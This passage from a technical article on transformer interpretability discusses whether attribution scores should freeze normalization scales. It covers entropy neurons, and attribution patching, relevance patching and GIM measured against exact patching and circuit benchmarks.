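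Freezing the normalization scale removes only the self-repair that comes from changes in that scale from an attribution score. Rushing and Nanda also found neurons in later MLP layers that partly cancel a head's contribution and stop doing so when the head is removed. The gradient can capture that response to first order whether or not the scale is frozen, because the response travels through the MLP and not only through the divisor.

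### Neurons that act on confidence

For most heads, the scale modifies an effect that exists anyway, but some neurons in the last MLP layer affect the output almost entirely through the scale. They are called entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the model's predictions (how spread out the probabilities are) while hardly changing which token ranks first. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how they do this.

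The unembedding of GPT-2 Small maps 768 numbers to 50,257 logits, and about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional space have almost no influence on any logit. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively in those directions, with unusually large output weights. Their output lengthens the final vector but adds almost nothing directly to any logit. The final layer norm divides by a larger scale when the vector is longer, which shrinks all the logits by the same factor and flattens the probabilities.

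The frozen score for deleting such a neuron is close to zero for every logit, and therefore for every logit difference and log-probability. The exact effect of the deletion is to multiply every logit by $s$ (ignoring constant biases), which lowers the entropy by approximately $(s-1)$ times the probability-weighted variance of the logits.

Suppose a three-token vocabulary has logits 2, 1 and 0, and a neuron supplies 36% of the vector's squared length and is orthogonal to everything else. Deleting the neuron multiplies the logits by $s=1/\sqrt{0.64}=1.25$, so they become 2.5, 1.25 and 0. The top probability rises from 67% to 73%, and the entropy falls from 0.83 to 0.73.

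| Metric | Frozen | Full | Exact |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Top logit | 0 | +0.72 | +0.50 |
| Top logit minus second logit | 0 | +0.36 | +0.25 |
| Log-probability of the top token | 0 | +0.153 | +0.094 |

Using a logit difference instead of a raw logit does not improve the frozen score here, although it helped a lot in the "Mary" and "John" example. The full gradient has the right sign but is too large.

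It does much better when the ablation sets the neuron to its average activation. If the activation is $n$ and the average is $\bar n$, the full gradient overstates the change in squared length by a factor of

$$\frac{2n}{n+\bar n}.$$

With an activation of 5 and an average of 4, that is only 11% too much.

Stolfo and colleagues used this kind of ablation to measure how much of a neuron's effect depends on the scale. They set neurons in GPT-2 Small to their average values on 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the final scale recomputed and once with it held fixed, and recorded the absolute change in loss. They call the fixed-scale result the "direct effect", whereas Baroni and colleagues use that name for an effect that includes the change in scale. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a large difference for six entropy neurons, in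 some cases leaving only a small fraction of the effect. They found similar neurons in other models, including Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

Stolfo and colleagues tested one of the six neurons by giving GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens repeated twice, which make the second half easy to predict. When they capped the neuron's activation during the repetition at its average from the first half, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents very high losses when the model is confidently wrong.

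The neuron's activation also drops when Stolfo and colleagues disable an induction head (an attention head that detects repeated text) several layers earlier. Part of that head's influence on confidence therefore runs through the neuron and then the final scale. Freezing the scale when computing the gradient removes this part of the head's score too.

### The same neurons with a linear last layer

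Baroni and colleagues' altered models allow a test of this explanation because they lack the varying scale. The researchers identified the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium and set each to its average activation on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. All three ablations changed the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm, even though the same neurons still had large weights in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero.

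Ablating all three neurons together in the original model reduced entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%, as you'd expect from a change in confidence that doesn't change the ranking of tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened the neurons, so the model without LayerNorm should be compared with the fine-tuned control, which still showed an effect. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the top three neurons moved confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models.

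Losing these neurons may be part of the reason that models without LayerNorm are overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. But it can't be the whole reason, because when Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three neurons in the fine-tuned control of GPT-2 Small, its entropy matched that of the version without LayerNorm, yet a gap of about 0.06 in loss remained. They still list the cause as an open question.

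### Newer models

The detailed measurements come from GPT-2, Pythia and other models released by early 2024, and later work suggests that not all of them carry over to other models. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2025) looked for entropy neurons in models up to Llama-3-8B and found neurons that write in directions the unembedding maps close to zero. These neurons had smaller output weights than other neurons, whereas in GPT-2 they have larger ones. A neuron with small output weights needs a large activation to increase the norm of the residual stream much.

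Their ablations also suggest that the neurons act by some route other than the normalization scale. They gave models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and replaced the selected neurons' activations with averages. In Phi-1.5, 2.5% of the answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's own knowledge switched to copying the prompt, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. They report 6.2% for Llama-3-8B. The models always output the highest-scoring token. Llama-3-8B's final RMSNorm has no bias, so changing its scale multiplies all logits by the same positive number and can't change which token scores highest. The switches in that model must therefore come from the small amounts that the neurons add to individual logits, which a frozen-scale score would include.

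Entropy neurons also don't seem to explain why chat models differ in confidence from the base models they are built on. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with very similar weights.

When the whole prompt changes, the final scale may matter less than the direction of the vector. In *Simulated Adoption*, Zhang and Lin (2026) studied questions that a model answered correctly until misleading context changed its answer. They split the change in the correct logit into the two parts used here, a frozen score and a scale term. The average ratio of old to new vector length was 0.978 in Llama-3.1-8B, about 1.01 in Qwen-3-4B and 1.06 in GLM-4-9B. These ratios alone would lower a logit of 15 by about 0.3 in Llama and raise it by about 0.15 in Qwen and 0.9 in GLM. The correct logit often fell from strongly positive to around zero or below, so most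 of the drop must have another cause.

*Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) also found that conclusions can hold when normalization is frozen. It used derivatives to measure how strongly selected internal signals affect the output, and found a positive gain in Qwen2.5 and a negative one in Llama 3.2. Both signs stayed the same when the final RMSNorm denominator was frozen. The internal normalization layers still varied, so this doesn't show what would happen if all of them were frozen.

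At internal layers, magnifying what remains after an ablation doesn't always reduce the damage. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) deleted four coordinates with very large values at the inputs to attention layers. In a model with 340 million parameters, average accuracy on four tasks fell from 28.9% to 4.5%. When the local scale was held at its value from before the deletion, accuracy fell only to 15.2%, so the rescaling accounted for 44% of the damage. In a larger model the effect was reversed, and freezing the scale lowered accuracy from 28.9% to 22.3%.

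Another reason not to generalize from GPT-2 comes from *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which found that each layer's output tends to partly oppose the previous layer's in Llama 3, Gemma, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen2, with an average cosine of about −0.2. It did not find this in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. This compensation comes from the following layer rather than the normalization scale, and it adjusts to the strength of the previous layer's output. Layers may therefore account for a larger part of self-repair in these models than in GPT-2. None of these newer experiments repeats the head-by-head comparison behind the 49%, so the size of that error in current models is unknown.

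### Whether a score should include the rescaling

The case against including effects that pass through the normalization scale rests on Rushing and Nanda's view that the rescaling is a side effect of ablation, which can put the model in a state that no input would produce. If the normalization hides the removal of a head that strongly supports the right token, the small ablation effect could lead you to dismiss that head as unimportant. They suggest freezing LayerNorm during the ablation and avoiding zero ablation.

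Entropy neurons are the best argument for counting effects that pass through the scale. They change the scale on ordinary text, without any ablation, and training has preserved their large weights despite weight decay. One such neuron can change entropy by up to 70%, so it's hard to call a score accurate if it gives that neuron almost zero. Stolfo and colleagues warn that direct logit attribution would miss the mechanism entirely.

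I think both positions are right about their own cases, which is awkward for anyone who wants one rule.

At least at the last layer, you can report the two parts of the exact effect separately: the component's own contribution $sF$ and the rescaling $(s-1)f$. For an entropy neuron, its own contribution is close to zero, and for a self-repaired head, the two parts partly cancel.

The second part depends only on how much the component changes the vector's length. A random vector with the same length and the same overlap with the stream would produce the same rescaling. To test whether the component's effect on the scale helps the model, you can keep the component's output in place and multiply all the logits by $s$, as if the deletion had changed only the scale. If the average loss on ordinary text rises, the effect was useful, and a score that omits it misses part of what the component does.

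## Attribution patching checked against patching one component at a time

To check the score of a component in the middle of a network, you have to apply the patch and rerun the model. Several groups have done this for large numbers of components, often on the same grammatical task. Most compared complete methods that differ in more than how they treat the normalization scale, which weakens the results as evidence about the scale.

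### Small and large patches

The usual task is indirect object identification, completing a sentence with the recipient's name, as in the prompt about John and Mary. Researchers had already worked out how GPT-2 Small does this. Some heads detect the repeated name, others carry that information to the last token, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name.

In 2023, Nanda patched many kinds of activations on this task and plotted each measured effect against its estimate. The two agreed well for head outputs, for the queries, keys, values and attention patterns inside heads, and for almost all whole-layer outputs, but poorly for the residual stream and the first MLP layer. Even for those two, the estimates roughly showed where the model stored the information about the names.

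LayerNorm is only part of Nanda's explanation. GPT-2 Small seems to use its first MLP layer as an extension of the token embeddings, and there are only about 50,000 possible tokens. Swapping a name therefore replaces one discrete value with another, and the gradient at the first value may poorly predict the effect of changing to the second. This problem would remain in a model without normalization.

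Nanda's results are scatter plots without error figures, but Zhang and Wang measured the same pattern in numbers. They gave models prompts that ask for a fact, replaced one token with a random one, and used the log-probability of the correct answer as the metric. These are the median relative errors in Pythia-410M, before and after the second-order correction described below:

| Patched activation | Attribution patching | With correction |
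|---|---:|---:|
| Attention heads | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neurons, after the activation function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Neurons, before the activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% |

GPT-2 Small was similar, with 5.1% for heads and 42.1% for the residual stream.

In the two rows for neurons, patching after the activation function gives a typical error of only about 4%, even though the patch still passes through every later normalization layer. Patching just before the activation function raises the error to 35%, so most of the error for single neurons seems to come from the neuron's own activation function. This fits Nanda's view that normalization matters little for small patches, but it doesn't show whether the same is true for the residual stream, where the patch is as large as the vector itself.

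Zhang and Wang draw a different conclusion. They argue that most of the error comes from the network's downstream response and not from curvature at the patched component. As evidence, they tried to correct the scores with the activation function's second derivative, $\frac12 f''(z)\delta^2$, and got errors above 750%. But this formula leaves out how strongly the metric depends on the neuron's output. If the neuron outputs $a=f(z)$ and the metric is $M$, the chain rule gives

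$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2}=\frac{dM}{da}\,f''(z)+\frac{d^2M}{da^2}\,f'(z)^2.$$

The factor $dM/da$ varies in size and sign from neuron to neuron, so a correction that uses only $f''$ could fail even if the first term caused all of the error.

The error also depends on what replaces the output. For heads in GPT-2 Small on the name task, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 13.2% when they set outputs to zero and 4.9% when they used outputs from other prompts. That is what you'd expect if zeros change the length of the stream more. But the order was reversed in Pythia-410M, with 9.4% for zeros and 13.3% for other prompts, so stream length can't be the whole explanation.

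### Relevance patching in eight models

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested a method with a frozen scale against single patches. They built 100 prompt pairs for the name task from three sentence templates, with the two names exchanging roles between the prompts in each pair. The metric was the logit difference. They patched the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, and computed the Pearson correlation between the measured effects and each method's estimates. In each cell below, the first number is for attribution patching and the second for relevance patching:

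| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.961 → 0.982 | 0.671 → 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.981 → 0.986 | 0.728 → 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
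| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |

Relevance patching does better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, where attribution patching was already nearly perfect. The improvement is largest where Nanda found attribution patching to be worst. Both methods do much worse on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested.

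But relevance patching also changes how the gradient passes through activation functions, so you can't credit the improvement to the frozen scale alone. The GELU function, which GPT-2 uses, multiplies its input $z$ by a factor $\Phi(z)$ between 0 and 1. Relevance patching treats that factor as a constant, so the slope is $\Phi(z)$ instead of the ordinary derivative $\Phi(z)+z\,\phi(z)$, where $\phi$ is the standard normal density.

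The difference can be large. Suppose a patch moves a neuron's input from −1 to +1, which raises its output by exactly 1. The ordinary slope at −1 is about −0.083, so the gradient predicts a change of −0.17, which has the wrong sign. Relevance patching uses a slope of 0.159 and predicts +0.32, which has the right sign but is still far too small. A patch to the first MLP layer or to an early stream vector can push many later neurons across zero like this.

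For the Qwen2 and Gemma2 models, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also halved the gradient where an MLP multiplies two branches together. They did not freeze the attention weights in any model. (Relevance patching has an optional rule for doing so, which is why the table of methods in the first section lists those weights as constant.) Frozen attention therefore can't explain the improvement, but the treatment of the scale and the activation functions still could, and the researchers did not test the rules separately.

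Their data could separate the two at the output of GPT-2's last MLP layer, which passes only through the final normalization and the unembedding, with no activation function in between. Any difference between the methods there must come from the frozen scale. The published correlations pool all the layers, so they don't show this difference.

Pearson correlation ignores the overall size of the scores, so a method that halved every effect would still get a correlation of 1. It also gives the most weight to the largest effects. For example, if the first of twelve MLP layers has a true effect of 1, six have +0.1 and five have −0.1, a method that scores the first layer 0 and estimates the other eleven exactly gets a correlation of only 0.30. The 0.195 for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Small may therefore come mostly from the first MLP layer, which would agree with Nanda's finding that the other layers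 were fine.

### The same test without LayerNorm

If the derivative of the scale causes the poor residual-stream estimates, attribution patching should improve in a model where every scale is a fixed number. Baroni and colleagues tested this on such a model, their fine-tuned version of GPT-2 Small. They used 480 name-task prompts with different names, places and objects, and patched the residual stream before each transformer block.

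Removing LayerNorm hardly changed the error of attribution patching. The comparison summed the absolute errors over all token positions in each layer, both for the model without LayerNorm and for a control model fine-tuned for the same number of steps with LayerNorm in place. The average improvement from removing LayerNorm was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers, so the model without LayerNorm did slightly worse. If the 12 layers are treated as independent, the standard error is about 0.024, which is about as large as the difference itself.

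Baroni and colleagues conclude that the limits of attribution patching probably come from other nonlinearities. The experiment does show that a GPT-2 model can have residual-stream errors this large without any normalization. This is evidence against the view that the model would be nearly linear without LayerNorm.

It doesn't show how much LayerNorm contributes to the error in the original GPT-2, because the weights changed when the model learned to work without it. The new model's attention layers and MLPs receive inputs of varying size, which could make their responses less linear and replace the error that LayerNorm used to cause. Baroni and colleagues found other signs that attention had changed, including a drop from 55.3% to 45.3% in the share of heads that give at least 30% of their attention to the first token.

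The experiment also doesn't test whether freezing the scales helps, because the full gradient and the frozen-scale gradient are identical in a model with fixed scales. That test would require computing both gradients in the original model and comparing them with the same patches.

Still, this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the frozen scale explains most of relevance patching's improvement. Both experiments used GPT-2 Small, the name task and the residual stream. Relevance patching raised the correlation from 0.753 to 0.968, while removing the varying scale did not change the absolute error. The activation rule is a plausible explanation for the difference, since the model without LayerNorm keeps its GELU functions. But one experiment measured correlation and the other absolute error, and a method can improve the pattern of the scores without improving their size.

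### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang keep the full gradient and add the curvature term, $\frac12\delta^\top H\delta$, to the score. They get $H\delta$ by differentiating $g\cdot\delta$, where $g$ is the ordinary gradient. This takes one extra backward pass and doesn't require the full matrix $H$. For large patches, they apply the correction in several smaller steps.

Their main measure is the average absolute error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Besides the name task and factual prompts, they used a "greater-than" task, in which the model must complete a range of years with a later year. Some of the results are below, with ten steps for integrated gradients:

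| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients | GIM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 24.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – | 30.6 |
| GPT-2 Small, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
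| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 75.1 |

On the name task in GPT-2 Small, one head that detects repeated tokens has a true effect of 0.77, the seventh largest. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.17 and ranks the head 27th. The one-step correction raises its score to 0.40 and its rank to 12th. So attribution patching can miss an important head even though its typical error for heads is small.

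The one-step correction more than doubled the error for Pythia-410M on the name task. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches that are too large for a second-order expansion. A second-order correction can also increase the error at a single normalization layer. In the earlier example, a whole-stream patch at a cosine of 0.9 changes the logit difference from $-g$ to $+g$. The full gradient gives $1.9g$ instead of the exact $2g$, but adding the curvature term gives $2.19g$, which is further off.

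The integrated gradients results are more relevant to choosing between the two gradients. Zhang and Wang integrate along a separate path for each head, so with enough steps their estimate must equal the exact effect of the patch. With every normalization derivative included, it comes within about 3% of that effect on the name task in GPT-2 Small and Qwen2.5-1.5B. This suggests that the full gradient's error there comes from using the slope at only one point. If you can run ten backward passes per head, you have no reason to freeze the scale when estimating single patches.

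On the factual prompts, by contrast, the error for both integrated gradients and the five-step correction stops falling at about 41% on Gemma-2-2B and about 64% on Pythia-410M. Using more steps doesn't seem to help. On the name task in Pythia-410M, integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35.

When two different methods stop at nearly the same error, curvature along the path is unlikely to be the cause. The measured patches and the estimates may not describe exactly the same intervention, or rounding may matter, since Zhang and Wang used mixed precision for everything except the gradients. Whatever the cause, a better gradient probably wouldn't remove all of the error in these rows. The comparisons on the name task in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama are easier to trust.

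### GIM on single patches

Zhang and Wang compared plain attribution patching with GIM, which combines a frozen scale with two other changes, on 13 model-task pairs. GIM had a larger error on 12 of them, and its error was three times as large for GPT-2 Small on the name task. It had a smaller error only for GPT-2 Small on the greater-than task.

GIM's scores have the wrong size, and they also rank heads less accurately than attribution patching's scores do. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, attribution patching found 88% of the five most important heads on average and GIM found 75%. For factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 46% and 24%. Multiplying all scores by the same number would not change these rankings.

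This is good evidence against freezing the scale only if freezing is what made GIM different, which isn't clear. Zhang and Wang write that they followed GIM's public implementation, but they describe only its change to the attention softmax, so their version may not freeze the scale.

The softmax change alone could also produce this result. It removes the part of the gradient that represents self-repair within attention, where other tokens gain attention when one loses it. The effect of a single patch includes that self-repair, so a method that leaves it out should tend to overestimate the effect. Zhang and Wang note that GIM was designed for a different goal and that their result doesn't count against it for that goal.

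However, in a smaller comparison in the same paper, with 20 prompts on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6% for attention heads and from 35.2% to 31.4% for neurons before the activation function. The second-order correction reduced these errors to 1.0% and 11.7%. This comparison doesn't seem to be limited to the five largest effects, so GIM may help with typical components while doing worse on the most important ones.

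The 20-prompt comparison also included AtP\*, an improved version of attribution patching from Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024). They mainly wanted to prevent false negatives (important components that get a score near zero) and made two changes to do so. One concerns the attention softmax, and the other drops some of the gradient contributions. Neither freezes the normalization scale. In Zhang and Wang's reimplementation, AtP\* reduced the error for heads to 2.9% but barely reduced the error for neurons, which was 33.8%.

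### Errors that components share

If many components have errors of the same sign, you can correct them all after measuring only a few. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that errors often do share a sign. In Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of a layer's neurons had errors of the same sign in roughly half of the layer-prompt pairs.

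Zhang and colleagues' method, Guided-AP, starts from ordinary attribution patching. It patches a sample of 64 neurons exactly, takes the median error in their scores, and adds it to the score of every neuron it hasn't measured. It then exactly patches another 192 neurons, those with the largest scores. Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons per layer, so this measures fewer than 2% of them. Its average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time only to check the largest scores.

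Guided-AP also did better than the second-order correction and integrated gradients. On the name task, its total error was 0.95% of the total effect, compared with 1.31% for integrated gradients and 1.47% for plain attribution patching. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the gradient-based corrections took too much compute to apply to more than 256 neurons, while the median shift applies to all of them.

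Zhang and colleagues did not test a frozen scale, but normalization is one possible source of these shared errors. A patch $\delta$ orthogonal to the stream $x$ always lengthens $x$. At a single normalization layer, this changes the metric by about $\frac12|f(x)||\delta|^2/|x|^2$ in size, and neither gradient includes that change. The change always has the opposite sign to the metric, so every neuron whose patch is nearly orthogonal to the stream would have an error in the same direction, which freezing the scale would not correct.

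Rounding can also produce a shared error, because every measured effect subtracts the same unpatched result and a rounding error in it shifts all the effects equally. Zhang and colleagues recomputed the reference values with a more precise final step and left the original estimates unchanged. Guided-AP's advantage in Gemma-2-9B then fell from 17.4% to 10.1% on the name task but only from 26.2% to 23.4% on factual prompts. Rounding therefore explains only part of the pattern. If normalization explains the rest, the shared error should change sign with the metric and grow with the square of the patch length, which would be easy to check.

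The errors also tend to recur across prompts of the same task. For attention heads in two Qwen models, corrections learned from 50 prompts reduced the error in each head's average effect by 75% to 79% on factual prompts. But on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, the corrections increased the error by 52%, so a correction that works for one task may not work for another.

### Changing only the normalization derivative

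None of these experiments compares the full gradient with one that differs only in freezing the scale. Relevance patching also changes the activation functions, GIM also changes the softmax, and Baroni and colleagues changed the model.

The missing experiment would take little compute. It requires one backward pass with the scale derivative, one without it, and exact patches for a sample of components. In Zhang and colleagues' work on Qwen3-8B, 1,600 exact patches of attention heads took 14 seconds.

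It would be even more useful to apply each patch a second time with all the normalization scales held at their original values. Let $P$ be the ordinary patch effect and $P_0$ the effect with the scales held fixed. Let $G$ be the full-gradient score and $G_0$ the frozen-scale score. The errors of the two scores are then

$$G_0-P=(G_0-P_0)-(P-P_0),$$

$$G-P=(G_0-P_0)+\big[(G-G_0)-(P-P_0)\big].$$

The first bracket, which is the same in both lines, is the error from attention, activation functions and everything else that isn't a normalization scale. The difference $P-P_0$ is the real effect of letting the scales change, and the scale term $G-G_0$ is the full gradient's estimate of that effect. The frozen score leaves the effect out, while the full score includes an estimate that may be poor.

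When $(6,0)$ is removed from $(6,8)$ in the earlier one-layer example, letting the scale change adds 1 to the metric, but the scale term predicts 2.52. This is why the frozen score was closer there. In a real model, the first bracket could add to either error or partly cancel it. Measuring all four numbers would show how much of the residual-stream error in the original GPT-2 Small comes from normalization, without retraining the model.

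## Scores checked by removing many components or input tokens at once

Patching one component at a time shows whether a score predicts that component's own effect. But researchers often use attribution to find a small set of components that accounts for most of a model's performance on a task, or the words in a prompt that an answer depends on. To check these results, they use the scores only to rank the components or words, remove many of them at once, and measure how the output changes. Methods that freeze the normalization scale tend to do well on these tests, but how much the freezing itself contributes varies a lot between models.

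### Why joint removal is a different test

The effects of removing components separately need not add up to the effect of removing them together. For example, suppose a single normalization layer has no $\epsilon$ or gain and the stream is $(5,4,3)$. The metric is the first entry of $x/|x|$, which is 0.707. Component A writes $(3,4,0)$, B writes $(2,0,0)$ and C writes $(0,0,3)$.

| Removed | Exact | Frozen | Full |
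|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | −0.152 | −0.424 | +0.014 |
| B | −0.193 | −0.283 | −0.141 |
| A and B | −0.707 | −0.707 | −0.127 |

Removing both components lowers the metric by twice as much as the two separate removals combined. When only one is removed, the norm of the residual stream shrinks, so the layer norm scales up the other's output. The full gradient is more accurate than the frozen scores for each single removal, and it correctly ranks B above A for single removals. For the pair, the frozen scores add up to the exact effect, while the full gradient predicts less than a fifth of it. The frozen total is exact here because removing the pair brings the metric to zero, which rescaling doesn't change. It would usually be wrong for a set whose removal leaves the metric nonzero.

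The frozen ranking is the best possible for one joint test, at least at the final normalization layer. The metric is the difference between the right token's logit and another token's, with no constant bias, and the test is whether the right token still has the higher logit after some components are removed. The difference is then $w\cdot x_S/|x_S|$, where $x_S$ is the sum of the remaining components. Because the divisor is always positive, the result depends only on the sign of $w\cdot x_S$. Removing the components with the largest $w\cdot c$ first, which is the order the frozen scores give, flips the result with the fewest removals. The full gradient adds $f(x)$ times each component's overlap with the stream, which is irrelevant to the sign.

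This argument no longer applies if the test records the size of the metric instead. In the example above, removing A first and then B gives drops of 0.152 and 0.707, while removing B first gives 0.193 and 0.707. The full gradient's order is slightly better even though its prediction for the pair is much worse, so a more accurate prediction of the joint effect doesn't guarantee a better ranking in a removal test.

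### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the circuit ratios

For input tokens, Edin and colleagues use two measures. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output on a prompt with $N$ tokens, and let $x_{-i}$ be the same prompt after the $i$ highest-scoring tokens have given way to an uninformative replacement, in their case the embedding of a whitespace token. Comprehensiveness is the average relative drop:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=\frac{1}{N f(x)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(x)-f(x_{-i})\big).$$

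If removing three tokens one at a time lowers an output from 8 to 4, then to 2, and then leaves it at 2, comprehensiveness is $(4+6+6)/24\approx0.67$. A higher value means the method ranked the tokens that mattered near the top.

Sufficiency uses the same formula but removes the lowest-scoring tokens first, so a lower value is better. It can be negative, because removing tokens that work against the answer raises the output.

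For circuits, the usual test is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025. It scores the edges between components, keeps the best fraction $k$ of them, and replaces the signal on all the others with its value from a second prompt. If $m$ is the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, the share of the behavior that the circuit $C_k$ recovers is

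$$r_k=\frac{m(C_k)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $N$ now stands for the whole model and $\varnothing$ for a circuit with no edges. The circuit performance ratio, or CPR, is the area under $r_k$ as $k$ goes from 0 to 1. It can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out edges working against the answer can have a larger logit difference than the full model.

The second measure, circuit-model distance (CMD), is the area between $r_k$ and 1, so lower is better. For CMD, the benchmark picks edges by the absolute value of their scores.

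To calculate CPR, the benchmark tests ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, joins the results with straight lines, and takes the area under the curve. The circuit with half the edges accounts for 40% of the weight, the full model for 25%, and all the circuits with 5% of the edges or fewer for about 7% together. Random scores get a CPR of 0.27 on average, nearly all of it from the full model. CPR therefore mostly measures whether a method can tell which half of the edges to remove, whereas a circuit is usually thought of as a tiny part of the network.

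### GIM's three changes

GIM, the method from Edin and colleagues, changes only the backward pass. Each change is meant to bring the scores closer to the effect of a joint ablation.

It freezes every normalization scale to leave out the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured, which the full gradient partly includes.

GIM also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. In the paper's example, an attention score is $QK$ with $Q=4X$ and $K=5X$. At $X=3$ the score is $12\times15=180$, so setting $X$ to zero lowers it by 180. The gradient at $X=3$ is $4\times15+12\times5=120$, which gives a linear estimate of $3\times120=360$. This is twice the true change because the gradient counts $X$ once through $Q$ and again through $K$. Halving the gradient corrects the estimate to 180. GIM does this for queries times keys, for attention weights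 times values, and for the product inside gated MLPs, where one branch of the layer multiplies another.

This correction is exact only if the change affects both factors equally. If a single head's output affects the queries but hardly affects the keys, halving makes the estimate worse. Edin and colleagues therefore call the rule an oversimplification.

The remaining change concerns the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights that sum to 1. Let $s_j$ be the weight on position $j$, and $g_j$ the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The gradient with respect to the attention score $a_j$ is

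$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}=s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k).$$

If the positions with large weights hold similar information, their $g$ values are nearly equal and the sum is close to zero. Lowering one attention score shifts weight to another position with similar information, so the output barely changes, although lowering both scores would change it a lot.

GIM recomputes the softmax at twice the usual temperature for the backward pass, which flattens the weights. For attention scores of 4, 4 and 0, with $g$ values of 1, 1 and 0, the ordinary weights are about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the formula gives a gradient of 0.0045 for the first position. At temperature 2 the weights are 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, and the same formula gives 0.030. The first position is no longer missed, although the larger number isn't the derivative of anything in the model. Edin and colleagues found the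 rule by trial, and chose the temperature using Gemma-2 2B on two of the six datasets they later report.

Earlier relevance methods avoid the softmax problem by freezing the attention weights. GIM does not freeze them because then no gradient would reach the queries and keys, and a component that matters only through its effect on the attention weights would get no credit.

### Results on the circuit benchmark

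GIM had a higher CPR than edge attribution patching and EAP-IG in all eleven combinations of model and task that Edin and colleagues report. EAP-IG here is the version that interpolates between the two prompts' embeddings. Some of the results:

| Task and model | Edge attribution patching | EAP-IG | GIM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Names, GPT-2 Small | 1.20 | 1.85 | 2.24 |
| Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.26 | 1.63 | 2.02 |
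| Names, Gemma-2 2B | 1.29 | 3.20 | 3.54 |
| Names, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.85 | 2.08 | 2.54 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.85 | 1.16 | 2.47 |
| Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.65 |
| Average of all eleven | 0.93 | 1.56 | 2.13 |

Edge attribution patching does no better than random scores on the name task in Qwen-2.5. GIM uses the same edge formula and a single backward pass, so its changes to the gradient account for the whole difference between the first and last columns.

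GIM's advantage nearly disappears under CMD, which ignores the sign of the scores. The averages are 0.07 for GIM, 0.07 for EAP-IG and 0.08 for plain edge attribution patching. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, GIM's 0.21 is the worst of the three.

Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling helpful edges from harmful ones. They also object that CMD gives a worse result when a method correctly assigns an edge a large negative score, because adding that edge to the circuit lowers $r_k$. The objection seems fair, but the near-tie still shows that plain gradients find edges with large effects of either sign about as well as GIM does.

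Normalization could well be one source of the sign errors, since the shared divisor can give an edge a negative full-gradient score only because it lengthens the residual stream vector. The benchmark results can't confirm this, because GIM's other two changes also affect signs.

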